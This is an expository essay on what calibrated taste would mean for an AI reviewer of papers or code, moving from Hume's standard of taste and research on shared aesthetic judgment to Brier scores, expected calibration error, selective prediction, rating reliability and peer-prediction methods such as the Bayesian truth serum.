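# What it would mean for an AI reviewer to have calibrated taste

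## What is taste, and what could a judgment of quality be right about?

Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse where no stated rule decides the question. Editors, wine judges and art dealers rely on it, as do the senior programmers who decide which code changes go into a project. An AI reviewer is an AI model that makes similar judgments about a piece of work, such as a research paper or a code change. In 2026, AAAI, a large annual AI research conference, supplied an AI review of every main-track submission, as Huang and Zhou note in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026).

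Suppose an AI reviewer gives a paper an 80% chance of being good. When a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about four in five of the days with that forecast. The reviewer's 80% can't be checked this way yet, because nobody has said what would count as a paper being good.

A reviewer's verdict is its overall score or its accept-or-reject decision. A criticism is a specific fault that the review alleges, such as that the numbers in a table do not add up. A reader can often check a criticism without deciding whether the paper is good. Verdicts are harder to check, so people who study them usually use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for quality such as a citation count or the rank of the journal that accepted the paper.

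Test-retest reliability is how closely a judge's second rating of an item matches the first, and consensus is how closely different judges agree about the same item. The two can easily differ. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated photographs of faces twice. Their ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked correlated 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation). For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. The raters' opinions about dominance were fairly stable but, to a large extent, individual.

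Accuracy is how well judgments match something outside the judge, such as a later outcome. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the judge is right, so that claims made at 80% hold 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well a judge's ratings separate good items from bad ones, whatever confidence comes with them. A judge who says "50%" about every paper, in a pool where half the papers are good, has perfect calibration and no discrimination at all. A judge who puts every paper in the right order but never goes below 90% has the opposite problem. (Usage varies. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which presents an AI reviewer trained with citations in view, counts closer agreement between ratings and later citations as better calibration, with no stated confidence involved.)

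A judge can be accurate or calibrated only if there is something to be right about, and philosophers have long asked whether there is in matters of taste.

### Hume's standard

The usual starting point is David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), which early on gives the case against any standard. On this view, when a thousand people hold different opinions about a matter of fact, only one opinion is true, but when they have different feelings about the same object, all the feelings are right, because a feeling does not represent anything in the object. Searching for real beauty therefore makes as little sense as searching for the real sweet or the real bitter.

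Hume more or less grants the premise but resists the conclusion that all tastes are equal. He argues that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would sound as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. In his view, people believe that tastes are equal only when the works being compared are close in merit.

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show that one judge can be better than another. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. The people with them laugh at both men until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key at the bottom, tied to a leather thong. Hume adds that the two men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but this would have been harder to prove.

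As Windsor points out in *Not Circular* (2023), a study of the essay, the key confirms the leather and the iron but has no bearing on whether the wine was good, which everyone present already believed. In the vocabulary above, it confirms two criticisms but does not test the verdict. Similarly, a reader who finds the arithmetic error in a paper has confirmed the criticism but still does not know whether the paper deserved to be published.

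For verdicts Hume turns to the judges themselves. A true judge has five marks:

- delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture (strong flavours are no test of a palate);
- practice in the particular art, including more than one reading of the work at hand, since a first reading comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought";
- comparison with other works, because someone who has only ever seen crude paintings will admire a crude painting;
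- freedom from prejudice, which includes the ability to take up the standpoint of the audience for whom the author wrote;
- good sense, to follow how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose.

Such people are rare, and their "joint verdict" is the standard of taste. But Hume thinks no standard can settle a difference that comes from age, temperament or the customs of a country, when neither side's judgment is defective. For example, a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

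### The charge of circularity

The best-known objection is that the account is circular. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, which Windsor quotes, good works are the ones that good critics approve, good critics are the ones with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are the ones who approve good works. The problem is also practical, because a developer reasons in the same circle if they pick an expert panel for its record of choosing good papers and then define good papers as the ones the panel chooses.

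Kivy replies that most of the circle can be broken. People show good sense and freedom from prejudice in ordinary matters of fact, so we can find those who have them without first knowing which poems are good. Kivy also suggests that delicacy of taste tends to go with emotional sensitivity in general. Windsor accepts the point about good sense and prejudice but rejects the one about delicacy, partly because Hume recommends cultivating taste as a consolation for people with strong passions, which would be odd advice if they already had delicate taste. Jeffrey Wieand replies that the circle affects only how anyone could identify the true judges, and that their verdicts might fix what is beautiful even if nobody knew who they were. That may be so, but nobody could use such a standard, and we would have no reason to think it exists. James Noxon defends the circle as a description of history,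 in which works survive because connoisseurs protect them, and connoisseurs earn their standing by appreciating those works. As Windsor says, this explains how reputations form but doesn't show that any of them are deserved.

Windsor's own solution uses a different part of the essay, the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens two thousand years ago and still pleases them in London, and we don't need qualified judges to establish that. People can draw general rules about beauties and blemishes from works that last in this way. If a critic spots a blemish that others missed, and a rule everyone accepts confirms it, that is evidence of the critic's delicacy. The example is a hand in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* that is too large for its place in the picture. Critics with a good record of this kind can then judge new work. The argument isn't circular, because the rules come from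 lasting works and the critics are then tested against those rules.

This is the strongest of the replies because it uses evidence from outside the panel, but that evidence can take centuries to arrive. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, so anyone who had applied the test in 1800 would have failed him.

Economists have met the same circle in ratings data and have a statistical way through it. Carayol and Jackson (2021), in *Finding the Wise and the Wisdom in a Crowd*, write the rating that judge $j$ gives to item $i$ as

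$$g_{ij} = q_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $q_i$ is the item's quality, $b_j$ is the judge's standing tendency to rate high or low, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error, larger for some judges than for others. Nobody knows the qualities without knowing which judges to trust, or the reverse. But if judges rate many overlapping items, one can solve for everything together. An item's estimated quality is an average of its ratings, after subtraction of each judge's bias, with more weight on the judges whose errors are small. A judge's bias is the average gap between that judge's ratings and the estimated qualities. The circle becomes a set of simultaneous equations, and the equations have a solution.

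The method's results depend on the ratings it is given, so it can't detect a mistake that the whole crowd shares. Carayol and Jackson define "true quality" as the average rating that an infinite number of unbiased people would give, and they acknowledge that a judge with low accuracy in this sense might still have good taste in some other sense.

### How much of taste do people share?

The view that Hume set out to resist has able modern defenders. The American Scholar's *Matters of Taste* traces it from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who called the trained eye "a product of history reproduced by education", to the literary critics of the 1970s and 1980s who came to see any list of great books as one group's norms imposed on everybody else. The same essay describes a disagreement that is hard to resolve on Hume's account. In 2004 the wine critics Robert Parker and Jancis Robinson fell out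 over the 2003 Château Pavie, a red Bordeaux. Parker gave it 96 points out of 100, while Robinson gave it 12 out of 20 and called it ridiculous. They largely agreed about its balance, complexity, depth and length, but disagreed about whether a wine from that place ought to taste like that. Both had ample practice and delicacy, and nothing found in the wine, like the key in Hume's barrel, could have shown which of them was right.

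Psychologists can measure how common this sort of disagreement is. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate how much they liked 100 abstract artworks and how attractive they found 100 male faces, then repeat the ratings a week later. Repeating the ratings separates lasting preferences from noise. Shared taste is the variation in ratings that arises because everybody tends to rate some pictures higher than others. Private taste is the variation specific to one rater's response to one picture that is still there a week later. The private share is the private part divided by the sum of the two, which is 1.34 / (1.34 + 0.46), or 0.74, for artworks and 0.36 for faces. If a rater's tendency to rate everything high or low also counts as private taste, the figures rise to 0.79 and 0.44. Two raters' scores for the same artworks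 correlated only about 0.2, while the same rater's scores a week apart correlated 0.71.

Other studies find much the same pattern. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, re-analysed ratings by Australian twins and attributed 69% of the total variance to individual differences for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found substantial shared taste for faces and landscapes but strong individual differences for architecture and art. They suggest that faces and landscapes, unlike buildings and paintings, matter to everyone's behaviour in similar ways.

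These percentages aren't fixed. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* cites an earlier finding by the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp that people share only about half of their stable taste in faces, and adds that the figure shifts considerably with how varied the faces are. As with Milton and Ogilby, people agree more when the best and worst items are further apart.

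Averages can also hide how much people disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty scores from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.98 across a set of images, while individual raters' scores correlated with one another at only about 0.40. An AI reviewer trained on such data could predict the average almost perfectly and still predict any particular person's judgment poorly.

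Liking is not the same as judging quality, since people can admire a book they did not enjoy, and Leder's raters were not art experts. But half of them were told to ignore their own taste and rate how much other people would like each picture, and the private share for artworks fell only from 0.74 to 0.68. The raters did not seem to share much of a public standard. Experts might or might not agree more. *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* cites research in which art experts' preferences differ from each other more than laypeople's do, because their training differs, which could make a joint verdict on paintings harder to reach.

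The subjectivist case looks strong for people's liking of abstract art, but it is less clear how well it applies to papers and code. A theorem can be false and code can crash, while an abstract painting can't fail in either way. The case gets weaker as a work makes more factual claims that could be wrong or has more purposes it could fail to serve.

### Four things a verdict can be about

So "this paper is good" can be several different claims, and "80% sure" means something different for each.

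| What the claim is about | Of 100 papers that get "80% sure", about 80... | When someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden fact | ...have a main result that is true | When somebody repeats the experiment, reruns the code or checks the proof |
| The verdict of qualified judges | ...would win acceptance from a stated panel | When the panel has decided |
| Reception over time | ...reach a stated level of citation or readership by a stated year | In that year, though opinion may change later |
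| Usefulness in practice | ...do a stated job for stated users | After people have tried the work |

The hidden fact is closest to the weather forecast and the key in the cask, but it has two drawbacks. Often nobody checks, and a paper isn't sound just because nobody has tried to refute it. It is also narrow, since a result can be true but not worth having.

A panel's verdict is quick to collect, but anyone forecasting it has to specify the panel. Huang and Zhou calculated how far reviewers agree at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference with public reviews. On a scale where 1 would mean that reviewers were interchangeable, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.33, and the average score from the four or so reviewers a paper gets had a reliability of 0.66. Forecasting what four particular people will decide is therefore different from forecasting what a very large panel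 of good judges would conclude, and confidence in the first forecast should usually be lower.

Panels also differ in what share of papers they accept. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested whether an AI model's verdicts on finance papers predicted publication in one of the field's top three journals within two years. A paper whose score was one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to get in. But only 6.5% of all the papers got in, so the higher score raises the chance to just over 9%. If "good" meant "will appear in a top-three journal", a reviewer that gave such papers an 80% chance of being good would be badly overconfident, because about nine in ten would not get in. This would be true even though its scores help predict which papers are more likely to get in.

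In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues take reception over time as the target. They define a paper's potential impact as the sum of its expected citations in every year after publication, without end. No one can ever observe the whole sum, so in practice they stop counting at some point, and they acknowledge that this underrates papers the field recognises late. They also cite Hume's joint verdict to support the idea that a research community's citations express a standard of taste. The comparison is loose, because Hume's judges are few and have to qualify, whereas anyone who publishes can cite. Citations are more like the test of time, but a few years of them is too short a test to rule out what Hume called "a temporary vogue".

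Hume thought that lasting admiration was a better guide in poetry than in science. Aristotle and Descartes were superseded, while Virgil and Terence kept their readers. A paper can collect many citations before it is superseded, or because people are refuting it.

Hume also writes that every work has a purpose and is better or worse as it suits that purpose: oratory should persuade, history should instruct, and poetry should please. For a code change, this kind of usefulness is perhaps the most natural meaning of quality. But a work's usefulness is tested only if somebody adopts it. If a reviewer's low score keeps a method out of use, no evidence will show that the score was wrong.

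### Right about one target and wrong about another

The same judgments can be well calibrated to one of these targets and badly calibrated to another. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 submissions, and an AI reviewer says of 300 of them that it is 80% sure the paper is good. If "good" means that the human panel accepts the paper, and the panel accepts 240 of the 300, the reviewer's 80% is exactly right. If "good" means that the paper will be among the 10% of submissions with the most citations, only 100 papers can qualify, so the reviewer would be right about at most a third of its 300.

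That example depends only on base rates, but real reviewers also differ in how well they rank papers for different purposes. Huang and Zhou compared five ways to get scores from a model on 232 ICLR submissions, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. When the model rated each abstract separately, its scores matched the human reviewers' scores about as well as any method's did (a correlation of 0.42). When it rated abstracts in groups of five, the correlation was slightly lower (0.39). But only the group scores were still related to citations after controlling for the human scores, and only they could rank papers within the accepted pool. Which method shows better taste therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict reviewers' scores or citations.

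Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tested nine openly available models and similarly found that the models' scores correlated only weakly with human reviewers' scores (at most about 0.15 when the models read abstracts) and more strongly with measures such as citations after five years. The models' stated confidence stayed between 8 and 9 out of 10 however large the error was. If we read that nearly constant figure as a probability, it cannot be right for two targets with different base rates.

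Citations and review scores do overlap as targets. After Tong and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two papers would get more citations, it also got better at picking the one with the higher ICLR review scores, improving from 77% of pairs to 88%. So the ability to rank papers by citations can carry over to ranking them by review scores. But if a model's 80% confidence is accurate for acceptance at one conference, we can't assume it will be accurate for acceptance at a stricter one, let alone for citations.

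## How is the calibration of a quality judgment measured?

Suppose a conference has set a standard that each paper in a test set either meets or doesn't, and an AI reviewer states the probability that each paper meets it. Measuring calibration then means comparing those probabilities with the outcomes. Developers rarely publish such comparisons. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) examined the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

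### The Brier score

The best-known score comes from weather forecasting. For each paper, take the gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 if the paper meets the standard, 0 if it doesn't), square it, and average over all $N$ papers:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A reviewer that is always certain and always right scores 0, one that always says 50% scores 0.25, and one that is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

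The squaring gives the reviewer a reason to be honest. If it believes that a paper has probability $q$ of being good but states $p$, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. A reviewer that believes 0.6 can expect a score of 0.24 if it says 0.6, and 0.33 if it says 0.9. If we averaged the plain gaps instead of their squares, the same reviewer would do best by saying 1.0. Statisticians call a score proper if honesty is the best policy under it, and developers sometimes use proper scores as training rewards for the same reason.

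In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. Group the papers by stated probability, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ papers, the reviewer said $p_k$ for all of them, and a share $o_k$ of them turned out to be good. Let $\bar{o}$ be the base rate, the share of all papers that meet the standard. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

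Calibration error is the mismatch between the probability the reviewer gave each group of papers and the share of that group that turned out to be good. Resolution measures discrimination, and it is high when some groups turn out to be mostly good and others mostly bad. Uncertainty depends only on the papers and equals the score of someone who states the base rate every time.

Forecasters usually call the calibration error "reliability", which is easy to confuse with test-retest reliability. The name is also odd because a larger value is worse, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest "miscalibration" instead. (They add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "good" and "not good", so their scores are twice as large as the ones here.)

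Now take 100 papers, of which 30 meet the standard. The uncertainty is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Three reviewers judge them:

| Reviewer | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 for every paper | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.80 for 25 papers (20 are good), 0.133 for 75 (10 are good) | 0 | 0.083 | 0.127 |
| C | 0.95 for the same 25 papers, 0.50 for the same 75 | 0.106 | 0.083 | 0.233 |

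Reviewer A is calibrated but doesn't discriminate. Like the judge in the previous section who says "50%" about every paper, A gives an editor no help in choosing between two papers. Reviewer C sorts the papers exactly as B does, but is poorly calibrated and scores worse than A, mostly because of the 75 papers C rated at 0.50. An editor who believed C would expect 37 or 38 of those papers to be good, when only 10 are.

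C's fault is easier to fix than A's. Anyone with enough past outcomes can see that C's 0.95 corresponds to an actual rate of 0.80 and its 0.50 to a rate of 0.133. Replacing C's scores with those rates makes C as good as B. This kind of correction can't help A, because A's output doesn't distinguish one paper from another.

Overconfidence about a single group can cancel the benefit of good sorting. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an example with six equally common kinds of event, with true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.55 in steps of 0.1. The base rate is therefore 0.30. The forecaster states the right probability for the first five kinds but says 1.0 instead of 0.55 for the sixth. The forecaster's resolution is 0.029 and its calibration error is 0.034, so it does slightly worse than someone who says 0.30 every time.

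Researchers often also report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not measure calibration. For reviewers of papers, it is the chance that a randomly chosen good paper gets a higher number than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.50 for A and about 0.80 for both B and C. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can raise all its confidences by the same amount without changing the related AUROC for right and wrong answers.

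### Expected calibration error

The Brier score is hard to read by itself, because 0.127 may be good or bad depending on the base rate. Expected calibration error (ECE) is easier to interpret. Sort the stated confidences into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that turned out right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of items in it:

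$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

C's ECE is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.367, or about 0.31, so its numbers are off by 31 percentage points on average. A and B both have an ECE of zero, so a developer who looked only at ECE would see no difference between the useless reviewer and the good one.

The result also depends on how we draw the bins. Wide bins can hide errors in opposite directions, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose a reviewer says 0.71 for 50 papers, of which 40 are good, and 0.79 for another 50, of which 35 are good. Its confidence is nine points too low for the first group and nine points too high for the second, and it ranks the two groups in the wrong order. But a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 contains all 100 papers, with an average confidence of 0.75, and 75 of them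 are good, so the measured error is zero.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each holds few papers, so chance alone produces gaps. If a perfectly calibrated reviewer says 0.80 for ten papers, the probability that exactly eight of them are good is only about 30%, and the observed share will differ from 0.80 by almost ten percentage points on average. These gaps don't cancel across bins, because ECE counts every gap as positive. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and measured its ECE on samples of 200 images with 15 bins of equal width. The measured ECE was systematically large, even though the true error was zero. They found that bins with equal numbers of items give more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. They also propose adding bins only while the share of right answers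 keeps rising from each bin to the next. Error from small samples is a serious problem for tests of taste, where 200 papers with trustworthy outcomes would be a fairly large sample.

Calibration is also harder to measure for language models because they tend to state only a few round numbers as their confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 answered multiple-choice questions, most of its stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100. Because so many answers fall at the edge of a bin, moving from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

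Comparisons between models, or between versions of one model, may depend less on the choice of bins than the absolute numbers do. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured the calibration error of a decision model called Laya before and after two kinds of correction. The error of the original confidences ranged from 0.133 with 5 bins to 0.156 with 20. But under all five binning rules, the original confidences had the highest error of the three versions, and the same correction had the lowest, reducing the error by about a third to a half.

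A reviewer's calibration depends on the set of papers used to measure it, whatever bins are chosen. Suppose that of the 25 papers for which B says 0.80, 15 are theoretical and all of those are good, while 10 are experimental and only 5 of those are good. B's 0.80 is exactly right for the 25 papers as a whole, but too low for the theoretical ones and too high for the experimental ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the general point that a model with good calibration on a benchmark can have very bad calibration on parts of it. So a conference with many experimental papers would need to check B's calibration on those separately.

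Calibration also depends on how the confidence is obtained. One can ask a model how sure it is, read off the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers, or run it many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Matta and colleagues compared these methods on 1,500 short factual questions, using a mid-sized open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. When asked, the model nearly always said it was close to certain, and the AUROC for telling its right answers from its wrong ones was 0.56, barely better than chance. When they took 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed, the AUROC was 0.83. Calibration error, computed by squaring the gaps before averaging, fell from 0.78 to 0.25. This is encouraging for factual questions, but it might not carry over to taste, because a reviewer could reject a paper 16 times out of 16 due to a fixed prejudice.

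### Selective prediction

An AI reviewer can use selective prediction, giving a verdict only when its confidence is high and passing the other papers to someone else, such as a human editor. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on how to weigh the harm of errors against the drawbacks of declining to answer.

Selective prediction lets a reviewer decline to judge a paper when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of papers on which it gives a verdict. Measuring coverage and the accuracy of those verdicts at every threshold produces a curve, and if the reviewer's confidence is informative, accuracy rises as coverage falls. Researchers often plot the error rate, which they call risk, instead of accuracy, and summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention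 without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains why accuracy on the answered cases is not enough. A reviewer could reach 100% by giving one safe verdict and declining the other 99 papers. Comparing reviewers at the same coverage is fairer, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which applies selective prediction to scientific claims, reports the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage.

Reviewers B and C are equally good at telling good papers from bad ones, but C is wrong about which of its own verdicts to trust. The AUROC for papers doesn't reveal this difference. Suppose each reviewer accepts every paper it puts above 0.50 and rejects the others. Their verdicts are then identical, and 85 of the 100 are right (20 acceptances and 65 rejections). But B is more confident in its rejections (0.867) than in its acceptances (0.80), while C is more confident in its acceptances (0.95) than in its rejections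 (0.50). If B keeps only its most confident verdicts, coverage falls to 75% and accuracy rises from 85% to 87%. If C does the same, coverage falls to 25% and accuracy drops to 80%, because its acceptances are right less often than its rejections.

This can cost a conference money. Suppose a wrong verdict costs as much as five human reviews. It then makes sense to send a paper to a human whenever the AI reviewer's confidence is below 80%. B keeps all 100 papers and makes 15 errors, which cost as much as 75 human reviews. C sends 75 papers to humans and makes 5 errors on the 25 it keeps, for a total cost of 100 human reviews, the same as sending every paper to a human.

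With enough labelled cases, a developer can guarantee a limit on the error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for AI models that judge other models' answers. The method uses labelled cases to calculate a plausible upper limit on the true error rate among accepted verdicts, and sets its thresholds to keep that limit below a target. It tries a second way of judging uncertain cases before abstaining. The error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested. Such guarantees need a lot of data. If fifty accepted verdicts contain no errors, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 6%. The paper also leaves subjective judgments, where taste matters most, to future work.

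### Repeat ratings and panels

All of these scores need outcomes, which may take years to arrive. Rating a paper again takes minutes, and repeat ratings put an upper limit on how accurate a reviewer can be. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 papers twice, without being told it has seen them before, and reverses its verdict on 20 of them. Whatever the right answers are, one of the two verdicts on each of those 20 papers must be wrong, so at least 20 of its 200 verdicts, or 10%, are wrong.

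There is a similar limit for numerical scores. Write a rating as $X = T + E$, where $T$ is the average the judge would give over many readings and $E$ is random error. Test-retest reliability $r$ is the share of the variation in $X$ that comes from $T$. Since $E$ is unrelated to anything outside the judge, the correlation between the ratings and any outcome $Y$ is

$$\text{corr}(X, Y) = \sqrt{r}\;\text{corr}(T, Y) \le \sqrt{r}$$

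Noise in a judge's ratings lowers their correlation with other measures, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If a judge rates the same papers twice and the two sets of ratings correlate 0.50, the ratings can't correlate more than 0.71 with citations, true quality or anything else. If the outcome is noisy too, the limit is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, the average score of an ICLR panel has a reliability of about 0.66, so ratings with a test-retest reliability of 0.50 could not correlate more than about 0.57 with it.

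Test-retest reliability sets only an upper limit on accuracy. A judge who scores papers by their length will have a reliability of 1 and may have no accuracy. The same is true of an AI reviewer whose settings make it always return the same score for the same input. A harder test is to change something that should make no difference, such as the wording of the instructions. When Matta and colleagues reworded factual prompts without changing their meaning, the share of the Qwen model's answers that agreed shifted by 0.16 on average.

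Averaging several judges raises the ceiling because their random errors partly cancel. If any two judges correlate $r$ with each other, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ judges:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For one judge with $r = 0.50$, half of the variance in the ratings is signal and half is error. Averaging three judges leaves the signal unchanged and cuts the error variance to a third, so the reliability becomes 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. The maximum possible correlation with an outcome rises from 0.71 for one judge to 0.87 for the average. The ICLR figures in the previous section fit the same formula, with 0.33 for one reviewer and 0.66 for about four.

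This works only if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose that 30% of the variation in each judge's ratings comes from quality, 20% from a shared preference for long papers, and 50% from random error. Any two judges' ratings will still correlate at 0.50, and the formula will still give 0.75 for three judges. But the correlation with quality is 0.55 for one judge and 0.67 for three. Adding more judges moves the panel's measured reliability towards 1, but its correlation with quality can't go above 0.77. No one could detect the shared bias from the ratings alone. This is a worry for panels of wine judges, and also for panels of AI reviewers, whose errors may overlap.

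Giving more weight to the better judges can improve on a plain average. In simulations of the method described earlier, Carayol and Jackson found gains in accuracy of a third or more. But that method also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and using another model to check the answer key relies on the same assumption. AI models had supplied the answer key for the tests on Laya, so *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* repeated the measurement without the 37 items (out of 1,065) on which an independent model disagreed. The calibration error fell only from 0.143 to 0.138. This suggests that errors made by just one of the models had little effect on the measurement, but it gives little evidence about errors they share.

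### Scoring without an outside standard

Sometimes no outcome will ever arrive, and there are several ways to score judges anyway.

The simplest test is whether a reviewer's probabilities are consistent with each other. A paper can't be more likely to be in the top 10% of submissions than in the top 30%, so a reviewer that gives the top 10% the higher probability has made a mistake, and we can tell without knowing anything about the paper. Matta and colleagues ran a similar test on two-step factual questions. Giving the model the answer to the first step can only make the question easier, yet on 31% of questions its confidence (measured by repeated sampling) was lower for the easier version. Passing such a test shows only that a reviewer's probabilities are consistent, and a reviewer that systematically overrates long papers can still pass.

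The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio uses repeat ratings. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, who developed it, reasoned that an expert should respond differently to different things and similarly to similar things. The ratio is

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{variation between a judge's ratings of different items}}{\text{variation between the judge's repeat ratings of the same item}}$$

with both parts calculated as mean squares, as in an analysis of variance. Suppose a reviewer rates three papers twice and gives them 8 and 7, 5 and 6, and 2 and 2. The top of the ratio is 15.5, the bottom is 0.33, and the ratio is about 47. Another reviewer gives the same papers 8 and 4, 5 and 7, and 3 and 3, and gets a ratio of 1.8. Dividing one by the other stops a judge from doing well by giving everything the same score, which would be perfectly consistent, or by scattering scores widely at random.

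The ratio does moderately well on tasks where we can check it. Twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from various distances. The ratio was calculated only from how far each ball travelled, and its ranking of the golfers had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by actual accuracy. Scoring each golfer by closeness to the group's average distances did better, with a correlation of 0.89. It probably helped that all the golfers were aiming at the same visible target, which is less obviously true of people judging papers.

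To use the ratio, one has to assume that the judge doesn't remember the earlier rating and is picking up on relevant differences. The second assumption matters more. A reviewer that scores papers by length gets a very high ratio, so a whole panel of such reviewers will look like experts.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, deals with a different problem: how to reward people for honest answers when nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The score for giving answer $k$ is

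$$\log \frac{\text{actual share who give answer } k}{\text{average predicted share for answer } k}$$

plus a separate score for the accuracy of the person's predictions. (The average here is a geometric mean.) If 30% of a panel call a paper excellent and the panel predicted 20%, those who said "excellent" earn log 1.5, which is positive. The others were 70% of the panel against a predicted 80%, so they lose a little.

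The scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks a paper is excellent will expect that view to be more common than someone who disagrees would. So they will think the panel as a whole probably underestimates how common the view is, and that giving it sincerely is their best chance of a high score. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made their answers more truthful.

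The argument for the truth serum assumes a fairly large panel whose members start from the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed. The truth serum also rewards sincere judgments whether or not they are correct, so if every judge sincerely overrates long papers, it still rewards them for reporting those ratings.

The "surprisingly popular" method uses the same two questions to find the right answer instead of rewarding the people who give it. It picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how many others would say yes. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree with them. The no voters knew the capital is Harrisburg, but they also expected most people to say yes. The average prediction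 for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual vote, so the method picked "no".

Votes and confidences can't always identify the right answer, even when everyone is perfectly calibrated and reasons correctly from the evidence they have. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions. In both, two thirds of people vote yes and are 67% sure, while one third vote no and are 83% sure. But the right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, so no rule that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. People's predictions of the vote do distinguish the two questions. They expect a yes vote between 67% and 95% on the first and between 17% and 67% on the second, so the actual yes vote of 67% is lower than expected on the first and higher than expected on the second.

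Their test closest to taste used 90 twentieth-century artworks. Art professionals and laypeople guessed each work's price range and predicted how many in their group would put it above $30,000. Everyone knows that most art is cheap, so people guess low when in doubt, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the professionals' majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high verdict from 50% to about 25%, and for both groups it agreed better with the true prices than majority voting did.

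The method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting over all 490 questions in the studies, which also covered state capitals, general knowledge and skin lesions. The reduction ranged from 48% on state capitals to 14% on general knowledge, where most of the predicted votes were close to an even split and so contained little information.

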